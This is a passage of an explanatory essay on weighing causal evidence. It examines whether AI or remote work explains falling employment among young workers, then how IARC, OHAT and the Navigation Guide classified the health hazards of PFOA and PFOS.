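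Cornfield's inequality shows why the dispute over young workers is harder to settle than the one over smoking. A gap of 19% means that employment held up about 1.24 times as well in the less exposed jobs. For remote work to explain the whole gap, jobs that must be done in person have to be at least 1.24 times as common among the less exposed. The equivalent figure for smoking was nine, and a correlation of 0.77 suggests that remote work easily meets the lower requirement. If, hypothetically, 80% of the exposed jobs and 20% of the others allowed remote work, it would account for the whole gap by cutting young employment in the jobs that allowed it by about 30%. That would be a large effect, but far smaller than a 161-fold increase in the risk of cancer.

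### Which viewpoints separate AI from remote work

Most of Hill's viewpoints support the two explanations about equally. Strength does so for the reason just given, and plausibility does because each explanation has a sensible mechanism. Analogy gives little support to either, because earlier waves of automation destroyed some jobs and created others, and remote work on this scale has few precedents.

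Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, it changed by +4, −1, −15 and −18 points in the four successively more exposed fifths. This gradient does little to distinguish AI from remote work as the cause, because ranking occupations by remote work would put many of them in the same places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also grouped US states by how much people there use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell most, by about 19%, in the states with the heaviest use. Use of Claude is closer to a measure of the dose of AI itself, unless those states also have the most remote work.

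Consistency needs more care because many of these studies rely on similar scores of what AI can do, so by the arithmetic above, their agreement counts for less than their number suggests. *What's Really Happening to Jobs*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) gives each college major an exposure score based on the jobs its graduates took before AI tools spread. It estimates that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for the most exposed new graduates. Fixing exposure in advance removes one bias, because graduates cannot have chosen their major in response to the later job market. It does not rule out remote work as an explanation, since majors that lead to AI-exposed office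 jobs also lead to jobs that people can do at home.

Other results disagree. Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in remote-work jobs but no consistent negative effect in AI-exposed ones. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a US household survey for June to August 2026 and found that unemployment among recent graduates had not spiked compared with earlier summers, nor risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence of a link with remote work. But their question differs from the one about payrolls. A graduate who wanted to write software and takes a job in a shop does not raise the unemployment rate, but she is missing from the software payroll. Orr and colleagues report a shift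 to lower-paying sectors, which fits this explanation. Lawlor and colleagues require that the results being compared address the same causal question, so the unemployment and payroll results should not be treated as a flat contradiction.

The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is also smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at about 21 and 23 points, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that changes to the survey's population weights explain some of the difference, but they too warn against extending the payroll figure to the whole economy.

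Temporality helps separate AI from other explanations, though less cleanly than it first appears. Deming (2026), in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, points out that when ChatGPT appeared, the junior share of new hires in Lambert and Schindler's four countries was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level. AI cannot have caused that part of the decline. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, similarly dates the rise in youth unemployment to before AI's rapid spread. In the payroll data, though, the most exposed jobs gained 13 points on the least exposed early in the pandemic, then returned to about their 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. They have since fallen about 17 points further. If the pandemic boom were merely unwinding, the decline should have stopped at the old level. Interest rates don't fit well either,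 because the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Remote work could still explain the later fall if its effect on hiring builds up slowly.

Specificity best distinguishes the AI explanation from the remote-work one. Using a record of what people ask Claude to do, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated jobs where AI mainly does the task from jobs where it mainly assists the worker. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of automating use, while assisting use had no significant effect. Remote work would not obviously produce this split. The effect of automating use also shrinks with age, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues count this as further evidence against the remote-work explanation. That claim is too strong, because a theory in which remote work hinders learning also predicts that the young will suffer most. For the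 same reason, comparison with experienced workers in the same jobs, a negative control in Lawlor and colleagues' sense, can rule out a general slump in those jobs but not remote work. The split by type of use is stronger evidence, but that regression includes no measure of remote work. Adding one would be a simple next test.

Two further findings bear on coherence and experiment. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 17.9 points to 9.1. Adjusting for interest rates, education and remote work together leaves 8.0 points, which could be due to chance. The adjustment for education removes part of AI's real effect if AI replaces what people learn at college, but leaving it out overstates AI's effect if graduates were struggling for other reasons. For remote work, a rival explanation, Lambert and Schindler have something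 closer to an experiment. They matched firms and regions with similar mixes of jobs and found that those that advertised more remote work in 2021 and 2022 hired fewer juniors in 2023 to 2025. But firms chose their remote-work policies, and whatever led to that choice may also have affected whom they hired.

This evidence supports the existence of the gap more strongly than any estimate of AI's share of it. AI probably explains some of the later decline, and the main reason to think so is the split between automating and assisting use. But nobody has good grounds for attributing the whole 19% to AI.

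### A design with the opposite bias

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that adjusting for remote work barely changes their result. The gap between the top and bottom fifths is 15.2 points with one measure of remote work and 17.3 with another. They also copied Lambert and Schindler's method and still found an AI effect, which suggests that the disagreement comes from the data. However, these checks all use one dataset, and if the measures of remote work are poor, every adjusted estimate will still include some of the effect of remote work.

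A better design would reverse the bias. Some jobs have high AI exposure but need people on site, such as bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks. Others have fairly low AI exposure but allow remote work, such as family therapists and some social workers. Researchers could compare young workers in the two groups. If remote work is what hurts the young, the tellers and clerks should do better, which would make AI look harmless or even helpful. If they did worse, remote work could not be the reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among jobs that people cannot do from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. That comparison removes most of the remote-work bias but does not reverse it.

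A weakness of this design is that online banking and office software were probably reducing the need for tellers and clerks long before 2022, which would make AI look responsible for the decline. Comparing young tellers with older ones only partly controls for this, because a firm that needs fewer people often stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, so employment falls first among the young whatever the cause. Researchers would need to show that the decline among young tellers steepened after AI tools arrived.

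Another approach compares firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. If growing firms adopt AI sooner, their growth hides some of the job losses from AI, so a fall in junior hiring among adopters would be stronger evidence of an AI effect. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI, which could make an effect of remote work look like an effect of AI. Comparing adopters only with firms that previously had the same remote-work policy would reduce this bias.

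## PFOA under IARC's classification rules

Hill's viewpoints help assessors judge whether human studies point to a cause, but not how much a rat experiment should count beside those studies. For cancer, IARC's 2019 Preamble settles this in advance, with a rating scale for each stream of evidence and a table that turns the ratings into one of four groups. In November 2023, 30 experts from 11 countries met in Lyon and applied these rules to perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA). IARC (2023) summarised the outcome that December, and the full reasoning is in IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025), volume 135 of its Monographs.

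Companies began producing PFOA in the 1940s and have used it to make non-stick coatings, stain-resistant carpets and food packaging. It hardly breaks down in the environment, and researchers have found it in the blood of every population they have tested. In 2014 IARC placed it in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans". In 2023 an IARC working group moved it to Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans".

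### How IARC rates each stream

A working group splits into subgroups, which review the studies and propose a rating for each stream of evidence. The whole group then revises the ratings and adopts them by consensus, meaning broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

For studies of cancer in people, there are four possible ratings:

- Sufficient: the studies show a positive association, and the group has ruled out chance, bias and confounding (distortion by some other factor) with reasonable confidence.
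- Limited: a causal explanation is credible, but the group cannot rule out chance, bias or confounding.
- Inadequate: the studies are too poor, too imprecise or too inconsistent to support a conclusion, or there are none.
- Evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity: several high-quality studies cover the full range of human exposure and agree in finding no association.

The same four labels apply to animal experiments, but the conditions are easier to check. A rating of "sufficient" normally requires an increase in malignant tumours, or in an appropriate combination of benign and malignant ones, in two species or in two independent studies of one species. A single well-conducted study can also be enough if tumours increase in both sexes. The rating is "limited" if, for example, the agent increases only benign tumours.

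The working group rates mechanistic evidence as strong, limited or inadequate. A strong rating requires consistent results from several experimental systems and a coherent overall picture. The group also records whether the strong evidence comes from people exposed to the agent, human cells or tissues, or experimental systems such as rodents.

Most of this mechanistic work concerns the ten "key characteristics" of carcinogens, which are properties that known human carcinogens often share. Researchers compiled the list from the agents that IARC had placed in Group 1 up to volume 100 of the Monographs. The characteristics include damaging genes, as ethylene oxide does, suppressing the immune system, as some drugs are designed to do, and interfering with the receptors through which cells respond to hormones and other signals, as dioxin does. A carcinogen need not have all ten, and some have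 only one main characteristic. Assessors can use the list to search for mechanistic evidence in the same way for every agent, without first choosing a theory of how that agent might cause cancer.

### From ratings to groups

The combination rule, slightly simplified, is as follows.

| Group | Meaning | Evidence that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient human evidence, or sufficient animal evidence plus strong evidence of key characteristics in exposed people |
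| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans | Two of these three: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, strong evidence of key characteristics. At least one must involve exposed people or human cells or tissues |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans | One of the same three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Anything else |

IARC can also place an agent in Group 2A if strong mechanistic evidence shows that it belongs to a class with a member already in Group 1 or 2A. According to *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer*, IARC has placed 135 agents in Group 1, 98 in Group 2A and 329 in Group 2B since 1971.

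Sufficient human evidence puts an agent in Group 1 regardless of the other evidence. However many species develop tumours, animal evidence cannot take an agent beyond Group 2B without supporting evidence from people, human cells or chemically related agents. Group 3 often reflects large gaps in the research and is not a finding of safety. If the evidence suggests that an agent is harmless, the working group may add a sentence describing it as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity.

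The rules also cover animal tumours that are irrelevant to people, like those caused by the imaginary solvent, which harms rats through a process human cells lack. If there is strong evidence that the mechanism causing some tumours does not operate in humans, the group sets those tumours aside and considers whether the rest still count as sufficient evidence.

In exceptional cases, IARC allows a working group to choose a different category from the one the table gives, if it clearly explains why. Two panels that agree on every rating could therefore still put an agent in different groups. Panels also have some discretion without this clause, because under the Preamble Group 1 "may apply" when animal and mechanistic evidence together meet the conditions. The requirement to give reasons at least lets readers see when a group departs from the table, which they might not see if a panel relied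 on judgement throughout. The 2023 group did not need the clause for PFOA, because the table already led to Group 1.

### The evidence on PFOA

The group had more than three dozen studies of cancer in people exposed to PFOA or its chemical relative PFOS. The studies covered factory workers, residents of polluted areas and people with ordinary background exposure. The strongest associations were with kidney and testicular cancer.

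Two populations provided the main evidence on kidney cancer. Workers and residents around a factory in West Virginia and Ohio had a higher risk, as did participants in a large US cancer screening trial who had more PFOA in their blood. The working group treated three studies from the factory area as one set because their participants partly overlapped. Two other populations with background exposure showed no clear increase overall.

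For testicular cancer, the group did its own analysis of 21 municipalities in the Veneto region of Italy, where a chemical plant had contaminated the drinking water. It used surgical removal of a testicle as a stand-in for the disease and found higher rates where average blood levels of PFOA were higher. But this analysis compared places rather than individuals, and the only other positive result came from the West Virginia and Ohio area. A study of US Air Force servicemen found no association overall, though their exposure was low. The group judged both cancer links credible but could not rule out other explanations, including related chemicals in the same people's blood, so it rated the human evidence limited.

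The group rated the animal evidence sufficient because tumours increased in both sexes of rats in one study that complied with Good Laboratory Practice, a quality standard for safety tests. Males developed more liver and pancreatic tumours, and females developed more uterine cancers.

The mechanistic evidence in exposed people was strong for two key characteristics of carcinogens, epigenetic changes and immune suppression. Studies linked PFOA in blood to changes in DNA methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active, and one study found that such changes persisted from birth to adolescence. People with more exposure also had more infections and weaker responses to vaccines. Experiments on animals and cells supported both findings.

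IARC placed PFOA in Group 1 because there was sufficient evidence of cancer in animals and strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people. The working group rated the evidence from human cancer studies as limited, but PFOA would have been in Group 1 even if they had rated it inadequate. If the mechanistic evidence had been strong only in human cells rather than in exposed people, PFOA would have been in Group 2A.

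### PFOS and the cost of one rating

The same group reviewed perfluorooctanesulfonic acid (PFOS), which manufacturers used in products such as firefighting foams. IARC rated the two chemicals as follows. The last row, derived from the combination table, shows how each would have been classified if its mechanistic evidence had been only limited.

| | PFOA | PFOS |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in people | Limited | Inadequate |
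| Cancer in animals | Sufficient | Limited |
| Mechanistic evidence | Strong in exposed people | Strong in exposed people |
| Group | 1 | 2B |
| Group with only limited mechanistic evidence | 2A | 3 |

The animal ratings differ because of the results in male rats. PFOS increased liver tumours in both sexes, but in males only benign tumours increased. In females, the combined count of benign and malignant tumours also increased. The evidence for a malignant effect therefore came from one sex of one species, and the group rated it limited.

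If the male rats had shown the same combined increase in tumours as the females, the working group could have rated the animal evidence sufficient. PFOS would then have moved from Group 2B to Group 1, skipping Group 2A, even though the studies of cancer in people remained inadequate. Small differences can change the category under any table of this kind, but the jump here is large, so readers learn more about PFOS from the separate ratings than from its group.

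### Strength of evidence and size of risk

PFOA's history shows that the groups do not grade potency, meaning how much cancer a given amount causes. The chemical was no more dangerous in 2023 than in 2014, but the evidence had changed. The number of long-term animal studies had roughly doubled, and there were many more studies of mechanisms and of cancer in people. A "strong" mechanistic rating also refers to the evidence, so a substance with a small but well-documented effect on the immune system can receive one. "Probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning, though "probably" indicates stronger evidence.

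A single classification also covers very different exposures. Workers who made PFOA and PFOS had the highest median blood levels of the chemicals, in the thousands of nanograms per millilitre. Levels were in the hundreds in contaminated communities and in the low nanograms in the general population. PFOA's Group 1 classification applies to all three populations, but their risks could differ greatly.

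### Are the key characteristics too easy to meet?

The chemical industry objects most strongly to the role of mechanistic evidence. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, argues in *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks* that activity in tests for the key characteristics does not distinguish carcinogens from other substances, and that IARC should not use such activity to raise a classification. The council would prefer assessors to propose a specific way in which the agent might cause cancer and then weigh the evidence for it.

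*Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments* (2024), a commentary by scientists at the consultancy Gradient, applies the same objection to the 2023 review. They accuse the working group of using the key characteristics as a checklist to upgrade both chemicals without properly considering the quality and relevance of the evidence. The mechanistic evidence did raise both classifications, as the last row of the table above shows. But IARC designed its rules to allow this, so the dispute is over whether this kind of evidence deserves so much influence.

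Researchers drew up the list by looking at known carcinogens, so it shows which properties carcinogens have, but not how often harmless substances have them too. The likelihood ratio in the odds rule depends on both. With ten characteristics, a harmless substance also has ten chances to match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 10% chance of appearing to show each one, that a carcinogen has a 50% chance, and that the ten are independent. The harmless substance will appear to show at least one about 65% of the time and the carcinogen almost always, so finding one or more multiplies the odds of a carcinogen by only about 1.5. Finding two or more multiplies them by about 3.7.

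The Preamble sets several limits on the use of mechanistic evidence. Oxidative stress, a build-up of reactive molecules that can damage cells, also occurs with non-carcinogens, so assessors should interpret it cautiously unless other key characteristics of carcinogens accompany it. Results from large automated screening programmes can only support other evidence. Tests on non-human cells are typically not strong evidence by themselves. If the evidence of cancer in humans is not sufficient, an agent can be placed in Group 1 only with both strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people and sufficient evidence of cancer in animals.

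The PFOA review seems to have respected these limits. IARC found consistent evidence for five of the ten characteristics, only suggestive evidence for gene damage and chronic inflammation, and too little data on the other three. Oxidative stress was among the five, but the Group 1 decision did not depend on it, so "checklist" is an unfair description of the working group's review. Gradient's scientists also complain that benign tumours drove the significant results in animals. That fits the liver results in male rats, where the clearest increase was in benign tumours, although malignant ones also tended to rise with dose. But the uterine tumours in females were malignant.

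The rules still have two weaknesses. The Preamble sets no minimum number of characteristics, and its definition of "strong" requires consistency and coherence but does not mention ruling out confounding. The studies linking PFOA to DNA methylation were observational, as were the cancer studies. Other chemicals in the same blood could have distorted both, yet the mechanistic evidence earned the top rating and the evidence on cancer in humans did not. Experiments partly explain the difference, because those other chemicals could not have affected them and they supported both the DNA finding and the immune finding. The immune finding had broader support because only it was also backed by tests on cells taken directly from people.

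A low threshold for "strong" could make it easier both to raise an agent's group and to defend the animal evidence against challenge. IARC notes that assessors would not typically dismiss animal tumours as irrelevant to humans when there is strong evidence of key characteristics.

The American Chemistry Council asks for more notes of caution like the one on oxidative stress, but it would be more useful to count how often harmless substances are rated "strong". The Council's objection concerns activity in laboratory tests, and harmless substances might show the same activity far more often than a working group would rate them "strong". Assessors could apply the full mechanistic standard to substances that long-term studies of people and animals have cleared, without being told which ones those were. The share of cleared substances rated "strong" would supply the missing half of the likelihood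 ratio, which is how often substances that don't cause cancer get that rating.

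## PFOA under the OHAT and Navigation Guide methods

IARC's table covers only whether an agent can cause cancer. Researchers have also linked PFOA to weaker immune responses and smaller babies, and two American groups assessed those effects with methods that brought systematic review to environmental health. Doctors use systematic reviews, which mostly compare randomised trials, to choose between treatments. Reviewers of pollutants also need rules for animal experiments and for observational studies of people, in which nobody assigned the exposure.

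*Systematic Review and Evidence Integration for Literature-Based Environmental Health Science Assessments* (Rooney, Boyles and colleagues, 2014) sets out the method of OHAT, the National Toxicology Program's assessment office. A group of 22 clinicians and scientists began developing the Navigation Guide in 2009, and a team led from the University of California, San Francisco, first applied it to PFOA. Both groups adapted GRADE, a system medical panels use to rate how much they can trust a body of evidence. Earlier assessors of PFOA had no such system. *The Navigation Guide Systematic Review Methodology* lists 14 previous reviews, all expert narratives, and only one assessed the quality of individual studies.

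### How OHAT reaches a verdict

OHAT's reviewers group the studies of an outcome by design and give each group a starting level of confidence based on four features: whether the researchers controlled the exposure, whether the exposure came before the outcome, whether the outcome was measured in individuals, and whether the study had a comparison group. Animal experiments usually have all four and start at "high". A prospective cohort study lacks only the controlled exposure and starts at "moderate". A cross-sectional study, which measures exposure and outcome at the same time, typically starts at "low", and a case report may start at "very low".

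The reviewers then adjust the starting level. They can lower it for five reasons:

- most of the studies have a serious risk of bias;
- the results disagree and nobody can explain why;
- the studies are indirect, meaning that they measured a different population, exposure or outcome from the one of interest;
- the estimates are imprecise;
- unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished.

Reviewers can raise the rating if the effect is large, if it increases with exposure, if the remaining confounding would have hidden the effect rather than created it, or if the results agree across species, populations or study designs. OHAT added that last reason to GRADE, and it is the closest of the four to giving credit for triangulation. *Systems for rating bodies of evidence used in systematic reviews*, a 2024 survey, notes that reviewers still need guidelines for building triangulation into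 their work.

For each stream, the group of studies with the highest confidence sets the level of evidence. High confidence in an effect becomes a high level of evidence, and lower confidence becomes a correspondingly lower level. OHAT is stricter about evidence of safety. Reviewers can conclude "evidence of no health effect" only if their confidence is high, and otherwise the evidence counts as inadequate.

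Reviewers then combine the human and animal levels in a matrix that gives a verdict of "known", "presumed", "suspected" or "not classifiable" as a hazard to humans. If one stream has no studies, they treat it as low. A fifth verdict, "not identified", applies when both streams give evidence of no effect. Finally, reviewers can raise the verdict if mechanistic evidence strongly supports the biological plausibility of the effect, or lower it if the evidence strongly opposes that plausibility. They can also reach a verdict without mechanistic evidence. Rooney and colleagues expect that strong mechanistic evidence alone could justify "suspected".

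### PFOA and the response to vaccines

OHAT found 148 relevant publications for the National Toxicology Program's *Immunotoxicity Associated with Exposure to Perfluorooctanoic Acid or Perfluorooctane Sulfonate* (2016). The strongest evidence concerned antibodies, the proteins that mark viruses and bacteria for destruction. A person with a weaker antibody response gets less protection from a vaccine.

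Four prospective and two cross-sectional studies had measured people's antibodies to vaccines. Two of the prospective studies followed the same children in the Faroe Islands, so the four covered only three populations. For each doubling of PFOA in their blood at age 5, the Faroese children had about 25% lower diphtheria antibodies and 36% lower tetanus antibodies at age 7. With each doubling, their odds of falling below the protective level were about 3.3 times as high for diphtheria and 4.2 times as high for tetanus.

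The results were less consistent across vaccines. Children of Norwegian mothers with higher PFOA levels had fewer rubella antibodies, but there was no such link for measles or tetanus. Among 403 adults in the Ohio Valley, where PFOA had polluted the drinking water, those with higher levels responded less well to one of three influenza strains. The reviewers attributed the differences to the vaccines, which vary in how strong and lasting a response they provoke, and did not lower their confidence for inconsistency.

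The reviewers did not raise their confidence in the human evidence either, so it stayed at "moderate". The Faroese children carried several related chemicals, and when researchers adjusted for the others, the downward trend with dose was no longer statistically significant. The Ohio Valley study helped address this problem because PFOA was the main pollutant there and PFOS showed no link with the response.

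The reviewers' confidence in seven experimental rodent studies started at "high". Mice that swallowed 3.75 to 30 milligrams of PFOA per kilogram of body weight a day made fewer antibodies against foreign blood cells. The reviewers lowered their confidence one level for risk of bias and raised it one level because larger doses had larger effects, leaving it at "high". In the method's table, moderate human evidence and high animal evidence together give the rating "presumed to be an immune hazard to humans".

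The mechanistic evidence did not change the reviewers' conclusion. One set of cell tests used about 310,000 nanograms of PFOA per millilitre, compared with at most 91,900 in the blood of highly exposed workers and an average of about 2 in the general US population. Other experiments found changes in the signalling molecules that help cells make antibodies, but no study linked those changes to the weaker antibody response. The reviewers judged that this evidence neither supported nor refuted biological plausibility.

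In 2023, IARC's working group counted weaker vaccine responses in exposed people as mechanistic evidence about cancer, whereas OHAT had counted such responses as human evidence of the effect it was assessing. The evidence stream a study belongs to therefore depends on the question as well as on the study.

### Disputes over "presumed"

In *Comments Regarding the Systematic Review*, submitted on the draft, the consultancy Gradient accused the programme of emphasising positive results over null ones and giving too little weight to risk of bias. It also argued that the verdict should be lower because there was no good evidence that exposed people were less able to resist disease.

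The complaint about bias is partly justified. Half of the animal studies used PFOA of less than 98% purity without an independent check, but the reviewers could answer that concern because these studies found suppression at doses similar to those in the other studies. However, none of the mammal studies concealed which animals would get which dose or kept the researchers unaware of the dose during the experiment, so there was no better-run study for comparison. Rooney and colleagues say that a dose-response relationship raises confidence because it makes chance a less likely explanation. It does much less to rule out bias, since researchers who know the doses could produce a gradient without meaning to. The upgrade for dose-response therefore offset the downgrade for bias without resolving that concern.

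The National Toxicology Program and its critics disagreed less about disease than it seemed. *A critical review of perfluorooctanoate and perfluorooctanesulfonate* (2016) found the human evidence insufficient to draw a conclusion about any immune-related health condition and warned against presuming an immune deficiency without a clinical abnormality. The Program also had low confidence in a link with infections. Its best example was a Danish study of 1,400 children, in which the daughters of the most exposed mothers went to hospital with infections 1.74 times as often as the daughters of the least exposed. For sons, the ratio was 0.57.

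The programme answered that weaker antibody responses matter across a population because they leave more people poorly protected, even though nobody knows whether a fall of 15% to 35% would affect a given person. This concern is reasonable, and the Faroese results on protective levels support it. It justifies "presumed to suppress the antibody response" better than the broader phrase "immune hazard", which readers may take to mean more illness.

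Six outside experts reviewed the draft in public, including Berit Granum, an author of one of the prospective studies, and a scientist from Dow Chemical. They agreed with the "presumed" rating and asked only that the level of animal evidence on allergy-related effects be lowered from high to moderate, which the National Toxicology Program did. The assessment is not a fully independent test of the method. The programme's *Peer Review Report* (2016) notes that OHAT had used part of the same evidence as a case study while developing the method. Its staff therefore knew some of the results before they settled the rules.

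### The Navigation Guide and birth weight

The Navigation Guide also uses GRADE-style initial ratings, but bases them on the evidence stream rather than a count of design features. Observational studies of people start at "moderate", rather than the "low" that GRADE gives them in clinical medicine, and animal experiments start at "high". Johnson, Sutton and colleagues (2014), in *The Navigation Guide*, justify the higher rating for observational studies by pointing out that randomised trials of pollutants are almost always unethical, so observational studies are usually the most directly applicable evidence.

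Johnson and colleagues found 18 human studies of PFOA and fetal growth, and pooled nine of them, covering 4,149 births. Each additional nanogram of PFOA per millilitre of maternal or umbilical cord blood was associated with a birth weight 18.9 grams lower (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 29.8). If the relationship is linear, a baby whose mother has the US average of about 2 nanograms per millilitre would weigh about 40 grams less than if she had none, a little over 1% of a typical birth weight.

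The team left the starting rating unchanged, so the quality of the human evidence was "moderate". The Navigation Guide then adds a step in which reviewers rate the strength of the evidence using labels adapted from IARC's. They consider its quality, the direction of the effect, any other compelling features, and how likely a new study is to change the conclusion. Johnson and colleagues calculated that a new study as precise as the best of the nine would have to find an increase of 18 grams per nanogram before the pooled result could plausibly be due to chance. They rated the human evidence "sufficient", which means much the same here as in IARC's scheme.

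One study that Johnson and colleagues left out of the main analysis, because its researchers had estimated mothers' PFOA levels with a model instead of measuring them in pregnancy, casts doubt on that rating. It covered more births than the other nine combined, in the polluted area of Ohio and West Virginia, and found a reduction in birth weight of only 0.185 grams per nanogram, about a hundredth of the pooled figure. When they added it back, the pooled reduction fell only to 15.4 grams, but the share of the variation between studies that reflected real differences rather than chance rose from 38% to 72%.

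The result changed so little because their statistical method gives studies more equal weight when they disagree. Weighting by precision alone would have given a reduction of about 0.2 grams, but that figure would also have been misleading because it would have come almost entirely from one study with modelled exposures. The effect per nanogram may also flatten at higher levels, and PFOA levels in that study's area were several times those in most of the other studies. But the test with a hypothetical new study assumed far less precision than this real one reported.

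The companion review of animal studies in *The Navigation Guide* series pooled eight sets of results from pregnant mice. Each extra milligram of PFOA per kilogram of the mother's weight a day reduced the pups' birth weight by 0.023 grams (margin of error 0.016 to 0.029), or between 1% and 2% of a newborn mouse's weight. Nine other sets of mammal results, which the reviewers could not pool, were mixed, and pups were generally heavier at the lower doses. The reviewers lowered the quality of the mammal evidence from high to moderate because few researchers had concealed dose allocation or worked blind to the doses, but they still rated its strength "sufficient".

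Lam, Koustas and colleagues (2014), in *The Navigation Guide*, combined the ratings for human and animal evidence using a rule modelled on IARC's. Sufficient human evidence leads to "known to be toxic", whatever the animal evidence. Limited human evidence with sufficient animal evidence leads to "probably toxic". They concluded that PFOA is "known to be toxic" to human reproduction and development.

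### Smaller babies and slower kidneys

The main objection to that conclusion is that PFOA and low birth weight could be associated even if PFOA does not affect the baby, which critics call reverse causation. During pregnancy, a woman's blood volume normally expands and her kidneys filter more blood. If her blood volume expands less than usual, she may have a smaller baby, and her kidneys may also clear less PFOA, so more of it stays in her blood.

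Lam and colleagues replied that kidney filtration cannot explain the smaller pups in experiments, where researchers set the dose. They also reviewed the research on mothers' kidney filtration and birth weight and found too little evidence to support the objection. They acknowledged that the objection was reasonable and that a modelling study had attributed part of the link between PFOA and birth weight to kidney filtration.

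The reply about animals shows that PFOA can reduce growth in mice, but it does not show that kidney filtration did not distort the human studies. Under the Navigation Guide, reviewers rate the human and animal streams separately and then combine them. Lam and colleagues instead cited the strength of the animal evidence as a reason to keep the human rating at "sufficient", and that rating was enough for a verdict of "known to be toxic". If they had rated the human evidence "limited", the verdict would have been "probably toxic", the term some of the team preferred. The team settled the disagreement by returning to the agreed definitions.

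The excluded Ohio and West Virginia study used modelled estimates of the mothers' PFOA, so kidney changes during pregnancy should have distorted its exposure figures much less. If the kidney explanation is right, the study should show a much smaller effect, though errors in the model or a flattening of the effect at high exposure could also produce one.

### Why "known" and "presumed" are hard to compare

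The OHAT assessment of PFOA covered its effects on the immune system, and the Navigation Guide assessment covered its effects on growth before birth. Neither covered cancer, though IARC has classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans (Group 1). The methods also differ in ways that would matter even if both teams had studied the same effect.

| | OHAT | Navigation Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for observational studies of people | Moderate for most prospective cohorts, lower for weaker designs | Moderate |
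| Starting point for animal experiments | High | High |
| Reviewers can raise the rating of animal evidence | Yes | No |
| Reviewers check who funded a study | Not among the standard questions | Yes |
| Mechanistic evidence | Can raise or lower the verdict | No separate stream in the 2014 review |
| Verdict on PFOA | Presumed immune hazard | Known to be toxic to reproduction and development |

The difference in starting points would probably not have changed the birth-weight result. Four of the nine pooled studies measured PFOA in cord blood at birth, and OHAT's reviewers might have started them at "low" confidence because the measurement did not come before the outcome. But OHAT carries forward the group of studies with the highest confidence, and the other five measured PFOA in blood taken from the mothers during pregnancy.

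The Navigation Guide's extra step matters more. In OHAT's matrix, moderate human evidence produced only "presumed", even with animal evidence at the highest level. If OHAT's reviewers had also rated the birth-weight studies "moderate", they could not have reached "known" without strong mechanistic support. The Navigation Guide team reached "known" because it could rate evidence of moderate quality as sufficient in strength. Conversely, the antibody studies might well have been rated only "limited" under the Navigation Guide, since the National Toxicology Program could not rule out chance in the Faroese results or fully separate PFOA from related chemicals. Combined with sufficient animal evidence, that rating would have led to a verdict of "probably toxic". The "known" verdict therefore does not show that the birth-weight evidence was stronger than the antibody evidence.

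Both methods also depend on judgement. Rooney and colleagues describe their confidence ratings as inherently subjective and claim only that the method makes reviewers document and justify them. For the Navigation Guide, nine reviewers rated the evidence separately and then discussed it until they agreed. Critics can use the written record to find the excluded study or the two adjustments that cancelled each other out.

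The question about funding, which the National Research Council had urged the EPA to add to its own reviews, had little effect on the PFOA estimate. Johnson and colleagues rated one of the pooled studies at high risk of bias because of a financial interest, and excluding it increased the estimated reduction in birth weight from 18.9 to 22.7 grams.

### What a matrix cell assumes about mice

When reviewers place a high level of animal evidence in a matrix, they assume that animal results apply to people to a fixed extent. The Navigation Guide team stated in advance that animal evidence counts as direct evidence about humans unless the species is a biologically inappropriate model for the effect. Lam and colleagues defended this assumption for mammals but not for the chickens, fish and flies in their review, and they lowered the ratings of the evidence from those animals. OHAT's reviewers can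 lower confidence for indirectness or let mechanistic evidence change the conclusion, but without a specific reason to doubt that the animal results apply to humans, they use the animal evidence level unchanged.

Under the odds rule, a positive mouse result should count for more when it better separates chemicals that harm people from those that do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mice show an immune effect for 90% of the chemicals that harm human immunity and 30% of those that do not. A positive result then triples the odds of harm to people. If mice show reduced birth weight for 90% of the chemicals that reduce it in people and 60% of those that do not, a positive result multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Starting from even odds, the probability of harm would rise to 75% in the first case and 60% in the second, but the matrix would give equally careful mouse experiments the same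 level in both.

PFOA activates a receptor called PPARα, which is less abundant or less active in human livers than in rodent ones, so scientists dispute whether the liver tumours PFOA can cause in rodents are relevant to people. But the reviewers had evidence that mice bred without the receptor still made fewer antibodies after receiving PFOA, so this difference between species is not a reason to dismiss the immune result.

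The one rat study found no effect on antibodies at doses up to 30 milligrams per kilogram a day. But female rats eliminate half of their PFOA in 2 to 4 hours, whereas mice take 20 to 30 days and people take 2 to 8 years. People resemble mice more than rats in this respect, so the negative rat result is weak evidence that people are safe.

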